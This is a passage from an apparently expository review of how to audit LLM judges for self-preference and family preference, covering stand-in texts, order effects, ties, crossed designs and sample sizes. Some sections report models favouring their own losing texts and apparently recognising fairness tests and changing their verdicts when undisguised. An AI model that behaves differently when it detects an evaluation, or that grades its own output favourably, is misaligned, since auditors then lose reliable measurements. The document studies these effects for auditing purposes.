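Roytburg and colleagues separated the two with stand-in texts. A stand-in text is a text by another model with the same measured quality as the judge's own. For each question on which judge J's text had lost to a rival's, they found other models whose texts had also lost to that rival's. J then compared each of these texts with the rival's. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and recorded the probability that J assigned to each verdict. For each question, they calculated

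d = P(J picks its own text over the rival's) − average P(J picks a stand-in over the rival's)

They then tested whether the average of d was above zero, using a paired t-test:

t = average of d ÷ (standard deviation of d ÷ √number of questions)

If d were 10, −5, 20, 0 and 15 points on five questions, the average would be 8, the standard deviation 10.4, and t would be 8 ÷ (10.4 ÷ √5) = 1.7. With five questions, t must exceed 2.1 to be significant at the 5% level, so this judge's apparent favouritism could easily be due to chance. Pairing by question matters because a confusing question raises both probabilities, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared increase.

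The researchers used this test to rerun four earlier experiments, with 16 judges, nine datasets and 37,448 queries. Two were the answer-key and panel experiments by the two Chen teams. The other two used news summaries and reading comprehension. For each task, the table shows the published results averaged over the judges, and the number of judges with statistically significant self-preference. Figures are rounded.

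| Task | Picks own losing text | Picks losing stand-in | Difference (points) | Judges with significant self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39.4% | 37.4% | +2.0 | 2 of 11 |
| Factual questions | 49.1% | 42.2% | +6.9 | 7 of 11 |
| Programming | 32.7% | 28.3% | +4.4 | 7 of 11 |
| Everyday requests | 38.4% | 31.8% | +6.6 | 5 of 8 |
| Translation | 32.2% | 27.4% | +4.8 | 3 of 3 |
| Truthfulness | 35.0% | 23.9% | +11.0 | 3 of 3 |
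| Reading comprehension | 32.9% | 35.5% | −2.5 | 1 of 3 |
| News summaries (two datasets) | 48.3% | 69.0% | −20.7 | 0 of 4 |

Of the 54 results, 28 remained significant. Chance alone would produce about three at the 5% level, so some of these judges really did treat their own losing texts better than the stand-ins.

The comparison also changed which judges looked worst. In programming, Qwen 2.5 3B picked its own failed programs most often, 50.1% of the time, but it picked the stand-ins just as often. Qwen 2.5 72B picked its own only 25.8% of the time, but that was 10.3 points above its rate for the stand-ins, the largest difference of any judge on that task.

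Larger models generally showed more self-preference. On factual questions, the difference rose steadily through the Qwen models, from 2.8 points for the 3B version to 19.3 for the 72B version. Among the Llama models, it rose from −12.6 for the smallest to 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. None of the 16 judges is newer than Llama 4 Scout, released in 2025, so the study doesn't cover today's leading models, which the trend with size gives reason to test.

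The results also depended on the rival model. In mathematics, Qwen 2.5 72B almost always preferred a wrong answer to a correct one by Mistral-7B, whether the wrong answer was its own (99.6%) or a stand-in's (94.7%). When the correct answer came from GPT-3.5-turbo, Qwen picked its own wrong answer 96.5% of the time and a stand-in's 57.7% of the time.

### What the 89.6% figure means

Roytburg and colleagues describe their best-known number, 89.6%, in several ways. In the abstract they call it a possible reduction in "measurement error", in the introduction they call it the share of measured self-preference that uncertainty explains, and in the conclusion they state that only 10.4% of self-preference bias exceeds the baseline. Their detailed results show how the number arises. In mathematics, Qwen 2.5 72B picked its own losing texts 54.1% of the time, 20.0 points more often than it picked the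 stand-ins. Going from 54.1 to 20.0 is a 63% reduction. Averaging these reductions over the 50 results outside the summary task gives about 89.5%, and including the summaries gives 93.5%.

The figure describes how much of a judge's support for its own losing texts also goes to other models' losing texts. The starting rate was never a measure of bias, so the figure doesn't mean that nine-tenths of proven favouritism was an illusion. On everyday requests, the tiny Qwen 2.5 0.5B picked its own losing texts 49.8% of the time and the stand-ins 50.0%, about what chance would produce. This counts as a reduction of 100%, although the judge had shown no sign of favouritism. Judges that preferred the stand-ins count as reductions of more than 100% and offset the judges that preferred their own texts.

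An auditor will learn more from the differences in percentage points. In the 28 significant results, these differences ranged from 1.0 to 23.3 points and averaged about 10.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that a judge picked its own wrong answers less often if it wrote out its reasoning first. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this with five judges and stand-ins, and found no consistent benefit. In mathematics, self-preference rose for three judges, including Qwen 2.5 14B, which went from −2.8 points to 18.4. On factual questions, self-preference fell for all five, from 23.3 points to 9.7 for Llama 3.3 70B. Four of the five picked their own losing answers more often, but their support for the stand-ins rose by more. The two runs used very different numbers of questions, so these comparisons are rough, but they show that the raw rate can move in the opposite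 direction from self-preference.

### How good are the stand-ins?

The test's reliability depends on how closely the stand-in matches the judge's own text. Roytburg and colleagues required both texts to have lost to the same rival, but one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. They also checked whether judges and their stand-ins had similar overall win rates, and found a correlation of 0.85.

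The news summaries show how the match can fail. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo picked the stand-ins 67% to 70% of the time, even though the gold judge had marked those texts as worse. GPT-4's stand-ins came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer models, and may have been better than its own summaries. The gold judge was GPT-5.2, from the same family as both judges. If it favoured GPT texts, it would have marked a GPT summary as losing only when that summary was clearly worse, but would have marked other models' summaries as losing even in close cases. The gap of about 20 points is therefore poor evidence that the GPT models were biased against their own writing.

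For questions with definite answers, the researchers also ran a stricter check, keeping only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so that mainly the reasoning and wording differed. Averaged over mathematics, factual questions and programming, three of the eleven judges still clearly favoured their own texts: Llama 3.3 70B by 13.5 points, Qwen 2.5 32B by 11.8 and Qwen 2.5 72B by 7.9, with standard errors of about 2.5. The other eight were at or below zero. A shared mistake can't explain the preference in those three judges, so this is the study's most convincing evidence of self-preference.

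Heckman's objection can also return here, because both texts face a better rival and so the forced choices are not between equals. Suppose the judge's own text and the stand-in are each one unit worse than the rival's text. The judge's ratings have a spread of 1 for its own text and the rival's, but 1.5 for the stand-in. By the formula for forced choices, an unbiased judge picks its own text 24% of the time and the stand-in 29%, so it appears biased against its own text by 5 points. If both texts were one unit better than the rival's, the same judge would pick its own 76% of the time and the stand-in 71%. An auditor can therefore run the comparison on won questions as well as lost ones. Favouritism raises the judge's support for its own text in both cases, whereas the effect of uneven certainty changes sign.

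Roytburg and colleagues provide some reassurance. They measured each judge's uncertainty on the lost questions using entropy, which is 0 when a judge is sure of its verdict and 1 when it is evenly split. Uncertainty about a judge's own texts correlated at 0.85 with uncertainty about the stand-ins. Judges that were unsure about one were usually unsure about the other, though a correlation can't show that the two levels were equal.

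### Stand-ins from the judge's own family

A stand-in by a sibling model creates a different problem, because the judge may favour the sibling too. Suppose a judge picks its own losing texts 40% of the time, a sibling's 36% and an unrelated model's 30%. Its self-preference is 40 − 30 = 10 points. If half the stand-ins come from siblings, the judge picks stand-ins 33% of the time on average, and its measured self-preference falls to 7 points. If all of them do, it falls to 4.

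The main analysis by Roytburg and colleagues allowed stand-ins from the judge's own family. The GPT judges in the summary task had no relatives among their stand-ins, but five of the eleven judges in mathematics, factual questions and programming were Qwen models, so a Qwen judge could easily have been shown texts by other Qwen models. The researchers repeated the analysis without relatives, and the average difference of about 2 points changed by only 0.3. That average covers judges with many relatives among their stand-ins and judges with few, so we can't infer much about any one judge from it, and the Qwen models' self-preference could be larger than the published figures.

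An auditor can solve this by keeping the two kinds of stand-in separate. Comparing the judge's own texts with those of unrelated models measures self-preference, which is 10 points in the example. Comparing siblings' texts with the same unrelated texts measures family preference, which is 36 − 30 = 6 points. The unrelated models need to have a different developer from the judge and, as far as anyone can tell, no training data in common with it.

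## Presenting the pairs and counting the evidence

Before showing the judge any matched pairs, the auditor usually fixes the judge's version, instructions and settings. The usual practice is then to show every pair in both orders, allow ties, and repeat some calls to measure how much the verdicts vary by chance. Each of these choices affects how much preference the audit finds and how many calls it needs.

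### One text at a time or side by side

If a judge scores texts one at a time, neither text can benefit from being listed first, and nothing in the prompt shows that the auditor is comparing them. But the scores are coarse, which can produce ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of pairs tied. When the researchers showed it 7,000 pairs side by side, it nearly always named a winner, even though it could call a tie.

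The answer a judge picks may be only slightly better than the other. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, and also scored each answer separately. The two answers' average scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10, yet for half the questions, each judge gave the same verdict at least 94% of the time.

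The format can even change the direction of a bias. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models requests for financial help under names that signalled race. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white ones, and Asian claimants 0.05 points higher. When they ranked requests side by side, they put Asian claimants 0.067 places behind white ones. These effects are small, but an auditor who used only one format would have missed the reversal. The safest choice is the format the real system uses.

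Scoring one text at a time doesn't remove every order effect, because the order of the scoring criteria can also affect the result. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the criteria changed which response ranked first in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the least affected judge.

### Both orders, and the reversal check

Many judges favour whichever text comes first, and some favour the last. If the judge's own text always came first, a preference for the first text would look like self-preference. The auditor therefore shows the judge each pair twice, once in each order, and counts how often it picks a different text the second time.

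Awuni and colleagues did this in their study of family preference, and the verdict reversed in 55.4% of pairs. Random error alone can't explain a rate that high. Suppose a judge prefers one of the texts and picks it with probability p each time, with independent errors. The verdict reverses if the judge picks the preferred text in one order and the other text in the other order:

reversals from noise = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

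This is largest when p is one half, which means the judge is tossing a coin, and even then it is only 50%. Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks the first text with probability q. The verdict reverses whenever it picks the same position twice:

reversals from position-following = q² + (1 − q)²

This is at least 50%, and it reaches 100% if the judge always picks the first text. The table shows what each judge's rate would imply if only one of these explanations applied.

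| Judge | Reversals | If all noise, picks its preferred text | If all position, picks the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% | impossible | 88% of the time |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% | impossible | 63% of the time |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% | 62% of the time | impossible |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% | 70% of the time | impossible |

A reversal rate below 50% doesn't rule out position bias. Qwen's rate would also fit a judge that picks the same text in either order on 58% of pairs and picks whichever text comes first on the rest. The direction of the reversals helps distinguish position bias from noise, because noise should favour the first and second positions equally often. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), 929 of a Qwen judge's votes were ties between conflicting verdicts, and in 905 of these the judge had consistently picked the first text.

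Awuni and colleagues averaged the two orders, so if the judge's choice changed when the order was reversed, each text got half a win. A judge that only follows position then gives every text half, so its position bias cancels out. But averaging also dilutes any real preference. Suppose a judge takes the first text in 80% of pairs regardless of content, and picks its own text in 70% of the rest. Its average support for its own texts is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%. This correctly measures how much its own texts gain in a system that shuffles the order, but in the pairs where content matters to the judge, its preference for its own texts is 20 points above an even split.

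It is better to keep all the pairs and report the reversal rate next to the average than to discard the reversed pairs. When Awuni and colleagues discarded them, the family preference they measured rose from 6.7 points to 21.1. They don't treat the larger figure as a correction. Discarding the pairs also changed the mix of questions and gave more weight to the steadier judges.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows another way to separate the two effects. The method assumes that first place multiplies a text's odds of winning by a fixed factor and second place divides them by the same factor. If a judge picks its own text 90% of the time when that text comes first and 60% when it comes second, the odds are 9 and 1.5. Multiplying these cancels the position factor and gives 13.5, and the square root, about 3.7, is the odds without any position effect. At those odds, the judge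 would pick its own text about 79% of the time, compared with a simple average of 75%.

### Allowing ties

A forced choice doesn't show how many pairs the judge would rate as equal. If a judge picks its own text in 55 of 100 forced choices, it might favor its own text slightly in every pair, or it might firmly prefer its own text in 10 pairs and choose at random in the other 90. Zhang and colleagues prove that an auditor can't distinguish these cases using forced choices alone, however many they collect.

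Some current systems let the judge answer "no preference". *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) did this and kept a verdict only if it was the same in both presentation orders. If the verdicts differed, it picked a winner at random. A tournament needs a winner, but an audit can count the pair as half a win for each side, which avoids the noise from picking at random.

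A judge that calls identical texts a tie may still pick a winner between similar ones. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, showed three judges 40 pairs of exact duplicates, and all three correctly called every pair a tie. They then showed the judges 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist. Llama 3.1 8B picked the same position twice in 58 of these pairs. Qwen 2.5 14B picked the same position twice in 32 and the same text twice in 27. Matched authorship pairs are much more like these 60 pairs than like the duplicates.

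Telling a judge to be stricter about declaring a winner can make it miss real differences in quality. For Qwen 2.5 32B, a stricter instruction reduced preferences between equally good answers from 25.8% of calls to none. But when one answer was slightly better, the judge picked it only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and declared a tie in most of the other cases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes ties between equal answers, which show that a bias has been suppressed, from ties between answers of clearly different quality, which show that the judge has lost the ability to tell them apart. An audit should therefore include some pairs in which one text is known to be better.

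### Hiding the test

Researchers who audit hiring take care to keep employers from noticing the experiment. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs of applications to the same job and never used a name twice at one company. The employer also had real applicants to consider. But an AI judge in a side-by-side test may receive two nearly identical texts in one prompt, and no others.

Lukk's results suggest that the way requests are presented matters. In one task, the models divided $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests were identical except for names signalling race, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. Lukk then disguised the test by giving the claimants different stories, with each story assigned to each race equally often across the experiment. Equal splits fell to 2%, and the average gap between white claimants and the other groups rose from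 $36 to $121. Lukk suspects that the models recognised the undisguised test, but points out that equal shares may be the correct response to identical requests.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined this further in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. For each field, they gave each of 12 unnamed profiles the same 40 names in turn, so that all racial groups had identical applications. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed.

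Some bundles repeated one application four times, changing only the applicant's race or an irrelevant detail. Others mixed applications of different quality. In the disguised bundles, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position, so an effect of race would show up across many bundles without being obvious in any one. The placebo bundles had the same structure, but all four names came from the same racial group and sex.

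In a separate session, the researchers showed each model its earlier request and asked what the request had been for, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open-ended one.

| Bundle | All four tied | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, different races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
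| Different applications, different races (disguised) | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, same race (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The second row is evidence against the idea that models tie applicants only to hide racial preferences, because they also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby. Recognizing a test may still have affected the verdicts, since the models took the hobby bundles for fairness tests too. Either way, a test in which every verdict is a tie can't measure a preference. The last two rows show that the multiple-choice question was misleading. It offered "fairness test" as an answer, and models chose it for most placebo bundles, which contained no racial contrast.

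### What the disguised audit found

None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', about half the advantage Lukk had found. The first estimate for hiring rankings was too imprecise to be useful, so Vohra and Ravikiran collected 12,000 more ranked applications. The combined difference between Black and white applicants was 0.008 places, with an interval from −0.044 to 0.060. That rules out a penalty as large as the 0.067 places in Lukk's study, but only for hiring. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 places in triage.

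To check that the analysis could find a bias if there was one, the researchers planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities but couldn't distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. This check therefore shows that the audit would have caught a large bias, but it gives little evidence about whether the audit would have caught a small one like those in dispute.

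Being listed first had a detectable effect, a gain of 0.11 places (interval 0.03 to 0.18). That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the data don't establish that position matters more. But in an audit that always listed one group first, the position effect could have looked like discrimination.

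The researchers also report their own mistake in a smaller test of a reworded rating instruction, where Black applicants' ratings appeared to fall 0.32 points behind white applicants'. The schedule had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points. Auditors who test a subset of their pairs should check that the subset is still balanced.

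### What carries over to authorship

In a label design, showing the same text twice in one prompt under two authors' names would probably produce only ties, so the auditor should show one label per call, as Chae and colleagues did. A text design has less of this problem because the two texts differ and judges routinely compare two answers to one question. The instructions can still reveal the test, for example by mentioning authorship. To check, the auditor can show the judge the prompt in a new session and ask an open question about its purpose.

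The auditor can build placebo pairs from texts by two models unrelated to the judge, treat one model's texts as the judge's "own", and run the full analysis. Any apparent self-preference must then come from chance or a fault in the design, such as a difference in quality between the texts. The auditor can also tell the judge to favour texts that contain a harmless phrase, then check that the audit detects this preference. This tests more of the procedure than altering the recorded verdicts would.

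The lack of clear racial effects is not evidence for or against self-preference. Lukk's results are consistent with training aimed specifically at racial and gender bias, and there is no reason to assume that such training also covers authorship. Whether a judge recognises the test may also matter less for self-preference. Judges in the preference-leakage experiment favoured models trained on the judges' answers without being able to identify those models' texts, and a judge can't deliberately conceal a preference it is unaware of. Hiding the test is still worthwhile, but it won't remove that kind of preference.

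### Counting pairs, not calls

Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications to 108 companies. The racial gap in contact rates had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points across companies, almost as large as the average gap. With up to 1,000 applications per company, they could identify 23 that discriminated against Black applicants, expecting no more than about one of the 23 to be a mistake. Making 80,000 calls to one model is like sending every application to a single employer, so the result may be very precise, but it describes only that model.

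For a claim about one judge, what counts is the number of different questions. Suppose the texts in each pair are equally good, so an impartial judge would pick its own 50% of the time, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent pairs needed is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 780

The values 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% chance come from the normal curve. The other two terms in the brackets, 0.5 and the square root, are the standard deviations of a single verdict at rates of 50% and 55%. The same calculation gives about 190 pairs for a true rate of 60%, and 4,900 for a rate of 52%. These figures are lower than the earlier ones for comparing a judge with human raters because here the auditor assumes the deserved rate instead of estimating it.

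Asking the same question again adds much less information than asking a new one. The earlier formula for a panel's effective votes also applies to repeated calls on one question. With ten calls per question and a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts, the effective number of verdicts is the number of calls divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. So 7,800 calls on 780 questions count as about 1,420 independent verdicts, whereas one call on each of 7,800 questions would count as 7,800. More repeats can't fix this, because at that correlation no number of calls on one question counts as more than two independent verdicts.

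A correlation of 0.5 between repeated calls is optimistic. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models to check answers against a reference, ten times per answer. On the main part of their test set, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, which made ten calls equivalent to between 1.8 and 1.07 independent calls.

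Repeats are still useful for measuring how stable a verdict is. In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question, and it took 11 calls on average for the majority verdict to match that of 50 calls with 95% probability. The order of the texts varied between calls, so these disagreements include position effects. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely output, reduced the disagreements but did not eliminate them.

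The simplest safeguard is to average all the calls on a question, including both orders and any repeats, and treat that average as one observation. Questions can also be related to each other. Vohra and Ravikiran had 480 applications in each field, but all of them came from 12 profiles, so the results might not hold for other kinds of applicant.

A claim about AI judges in general requires testing many judges, and models from the same developer aren't independent of each other. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models from eight companies, one of which supplied seven, and grouped them by company when calculating uncertainty. The analysis therefore had eight groups rather than 25 independent judges. The choice of unit can determine whether a result looks significant. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges gave 1,000 votes on 100 pairs. The result was 2.03 standard errors from zero when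 every vote was treated as independent, just past the usual threshold of 1.96, but only 1.52 when each pair was treated as one observation.

### One version, one prompt

Usami and colleagues define a judge as the combination of a model version, its instructions, its settings and the software that runs the model and reads its answers. Changing any of these makes a new judge, which may behave differently. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. The average gap between groups may vary less than individual verdicts, as it did when Vohra and Ravikiran changed their wording, but an auditor has to test this.

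Companies also update models under the same public name, so Lukk used dated versions where they were available. Open-weight models are easier to keep fixed because anyone can save a copy and run it again.

A fixed judge can make different errors when the writer changes. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three fixed judges assess code written by 35 AI systems and used software tests to determine which solutions worked. The judges wrongly accepted a larger share of the failed solutions from more capable systems. When Li corrected the judges' verdicts on a new version of a system with error rates measured on the old version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. In an audit of self-preference, the judge is also one of the writers, so updating the model changes both, and the auditor has to collect new texts as well as new verdicts.

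## Separating family preference from quality by crossing judges and candidates

Matching two texts on quality requires a quality reference, and every reference contains errors. A crossed design avoids much of this problem by having every judge evaluate texts from every family, so the auditor can compare how different judges treat the same texts. A text's quality doesn't depend on who reads it, so if two judges treat it differently, the difference must come from the judges.

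### The same players under different referees

Economists have used this idea to study people who could not be put into matched pairs. *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (Price and Wolfers, 2010) examined American professional basketball, where a crew of referees calls fouls on players. Some players play more roughly than others, but the same players meet different crews over a season. Players had more fouls called against them by crews of the opposite race than by crews of their own. The difference was large enough to affect the outcome of an appreciable number of games.

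Some invented figures for fouls per game show how the comparison works:

| | White players | Black players |
|---|---|---|
| White crews | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Black crews | 4.2 | 4.3 |

White crews call 0.5 more fouls on Black players than on white players, while Black crews call only 0.1 more. Rough play can't explain the difference of 0.4 if both kinds of crew see the same mix of players and games. But the table doesn't show which crews are biased. If Black crews are fair, white crews call 0.4 too many fouls on Black players relative to white ones. If white crews are fair, Black players commit 0.5 more fouls, and Black crews overlook most of them. Price and Wolfers state that they can't tell which is true from their results either.

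AI judges make the comparison cleaner in one respect, because two models can read exactly the same text, whereas two crews never referee the same game.

### Comparing judges instead of texts

Awuni and colleagues studied family preference using judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. For each of 194 general requests, every judge compared the answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, which gave 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 verdicts. A judge's support for a family is the share of comparisons in which it picks that family's text, counting a verdict that reverses when the order is swapped as half a win.

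The support that judge j gives candidate family c has four parts:

P(j, c) = m + a<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>c</sub> + g<sub>jc</sub>

Here m is the overall average, a is the judge's general generosity, b is how much the judges as a group like family c's texts, and g is any extra support that this judge gives this family. Every comparison awards exactly one win, so each judge's average is 50%, which makes m equal to 0.5 and a equal to zero. By convention, the b values add up to zero, and so do the g values for each judge and for each candidate family.

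An auditor could compare a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the other three. Writing b and g for the judge's own family, this gives

(0.5 + b + g) − (0.5 − b/3 − g/3) = 4/3 × (b + g)

The result still contains b, so a family that writes well will make its judge look biased. The alternative is to keep the candidate family fixed and compare its own judge with the three outside judges:

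(0.5 + b + g) − (0.5 + b − g/3) = 4/3 × g

This second quantity, in which b cancels, is the own-judge lift. The two calculations give very different results from the same verdicts. The table gives all figures as percentages or percentage points, and some differ slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.

| Family | Its own judge's support | That judge's support for other families | Outside judges' support for this family | Gap within the judge | Own-judge lift |
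|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 48.6 | 45.9 | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 48.6 | 50.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 50.1 | 42.1 | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The gap between how much a judge favors its own family's texts and how much it favors other families' texts mostly measured writing ability, since it correlated at 0.95 with how well each family wrote. By this measure, Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks impartial, but outside judges also liked Qwen's texts best and Yi's least. When each family's judge is compared with outside judges, Qwen and Yi give their own texts the same lift.

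Both methods give an average of 6.7 points, because the quality terms cancel across the four families. An auditor who wants only the panel's average can use either one, but the first method is misleading about individual families.

### Checking the result

A lift of this size would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0002). The lift also held up when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human opinion. They had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing who wrote them, and the two annotators they retained agreed on 266. In the 248 of these that were usable, adding the human verdict to a regression barely changed the family effect, from 0.370 to 0.382 on the log-odds scale. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so this check is useful but can't rule out small differences in quality.

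The estimate depends little on any one judge once the model above removes the quality terms. It is about 6.5 points without Qwen's judge, and between 6.2 and 7.9 points whichever judge is dropped. When Awuni and colleagues dropped Qwen's judge, the average fell from 6.7 points to 3.7 because they kept Qwen's texts in the contest. Those texts were the strongest, and only judges from other families now scored them, which raised the outside average and mixed quality with family preference again.

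The estimated effect was positive in all 72 versions of the analysis, but its size ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points depending on the treatment of ties, the source of the requests and the size of the judges.

The lift also depends on the task. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) made the same calculation with large Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 judges, which compared feedback that smaller models from the same three families had written on short stories. The lifts were +3.8 points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen. So Qwen's judge favoured its family's answers to general requests but was harder on its family's story feedback than the outside judges were. Some of the smaller models had received extra training for the task, which may have changed their style, and the paper gives no margins of error for the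 lifts. Even so, a family's lift on one task may not apply to another.

### How far each judge leans

The own-judge lift exaggerates how far each judge leans towards its own family, because the outside judges favour their own families too. Suppose that four families write equally well and that each judge adds δ to its own family's chance of winning any comparison. A family then gets 0.5 + δ from its own judge. An outside judge compares that family's texts with three rivals. One rival belongs to the outside judge's own family, which costs the text δ, and the other two comparisons are fair. The average support from outside judges is therefore 0.5 − δ/3, and

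lift = (0.5 + δ) − (0.5 − δ/3) = 4δ/3

A lift of 6.7 points therefore means a lean of about 5 points. The published averages fit this well. Judges gave their own families 55.1% support, about 5 points above an even split, and other families 48.3%, just under 2 points below it.

With k families, the lift is the lean, δ, times k ÷ (k − 1). That makes it twice the lean with two families and 11% larger with ten.

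The judges needn't all lean equally. If each judge has its own δ, which it applies equally against every rival, the four lifts can be solved for the four leans:

| Judge | Own-judge lift | Estimated lean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Qwen | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Yi | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama | 3.4 | 1.3 |

Even an impartial Llama judge would have shown a lift of about 2 points, because each of the other judges marked Llama's texts down when comparing them with texts from its own family. The 95% interval for Llama's lift, 0.7 to 6.0 points, excludes zero but includes 2, so the evidence doesn't establish that Llama's judge was partial.

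Another possibility is that a judge barely distinguishes good texts from bad, like two of those tested by Chae and colleagues. Outside judges gave Yi's texts 42.1% of the wins. A Yi judge that chose at random would give them 50%, a lift of 7.9 points with no favouritism. The real Yi judge gave them 49.7%. An auditor can distinguish poor judgement from favouritism by checking how the judge ranks the other families. A judge that barely distinguishes quality will give them all about the same support, while a biased but competent one will agree with the outside judges about which write better. Poor judgement can't fully explain the Gemma judge's result, because that judge gave its family's below-average texts 54.3%, more than the 50% expected by chance.

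### Why two judges are not enough

In the résumé experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each compared their own summaries with those of the other two models, so each comparison had only two judges. DeepSeek preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 28 points, but GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek's summaries, by 39 points. DeepSeek's result may therefore reflect the quality of its summaries rather than self-preference.

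The table converts these gaps into the share of comparisons won by the first model in each pair:

| Pair | Wins given by the first model's judge | Wins given by the second model's judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek against GPT-4o | 64.0% | 69.5% | −5.5 |
| DeepSeek against Llama | 84.5% | 53.4% | +31.1 |
| GPT-4o against Llama | 72.5% | 49.2% | +23.3 |

Suppose DeepSeek's summaries deserve to beat GPT-4o's in a share q of comparisons. DeepSeek's judge gives them q + d, where d is its bias towards its own summaries. GPT-4o's judge gives them q − g, where g is its bias towards its own. Subtracting gives

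(q + d) − (q − g) = d + g

The quality term cancels, leaving only the sum of the two judges' biases. Here the sum is −5.5 points, so at least one judge was biased against its own summaries. The verdicts fit different splits of this sum equally well. If DeepSeek's summaries deserved 64% of the wins, DeepSeek's judge was unbiased and GPT-4o's judge underrated its own summaries by 5.5 points. If they deserved 55%, DeepSeek's judge overrated them by 9 points and GPT-4o's judge underrated its own by 14.5.

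The two comparisons with Llama have large positive sums, although Llama looked nearly neutral as a judge in the raw figures, choosing its own summaries about half the time against either rival. If those summaries were much weaker than the rivals', an accurate, unbiased judge would have chosen them less often. Llama may have favoured its own writing or had trouble telling the summaries apart.

A third judge could separate the two biases. Suppose Llama had compared DeepSeek's summaries with GPT-4o's and picked DeepSeek's 60% of the time. If Llama had no reason to favour either, q would be 60%. DeepSeek would then have a bias of 4 points towards its own summaries, and GPT-4o a bias of 9.5 points against its own. Xu and colleagues gave each model only pairs that included its own summary, so their experiment has no such comparison.

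### Eight judges and 620 clinical questions

The medical experiment by Ansari and colleagues applies the crossed design to much newer models. Each model ranked all eight models' answers to every question. The average own-judge lift was 1.22 places (interval 1.18 to 1.26).

The published averages also allow us to work out where each model's answers stood with the other judges and with their author, where 1 is the best place and 8 the worst:

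| Model | Average place from the other seven judges | Average place from its own judge | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

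A judge's win rate depends only on the third column. This is why Opus had the highest win rate even though the other judges also placed it near the top, and why Qwen 3.5 122B had a low one even though it placed its own answers higher than the other judges did. Sol placed its own answers almost at the top, while the other judges placed them in the middle of the field.

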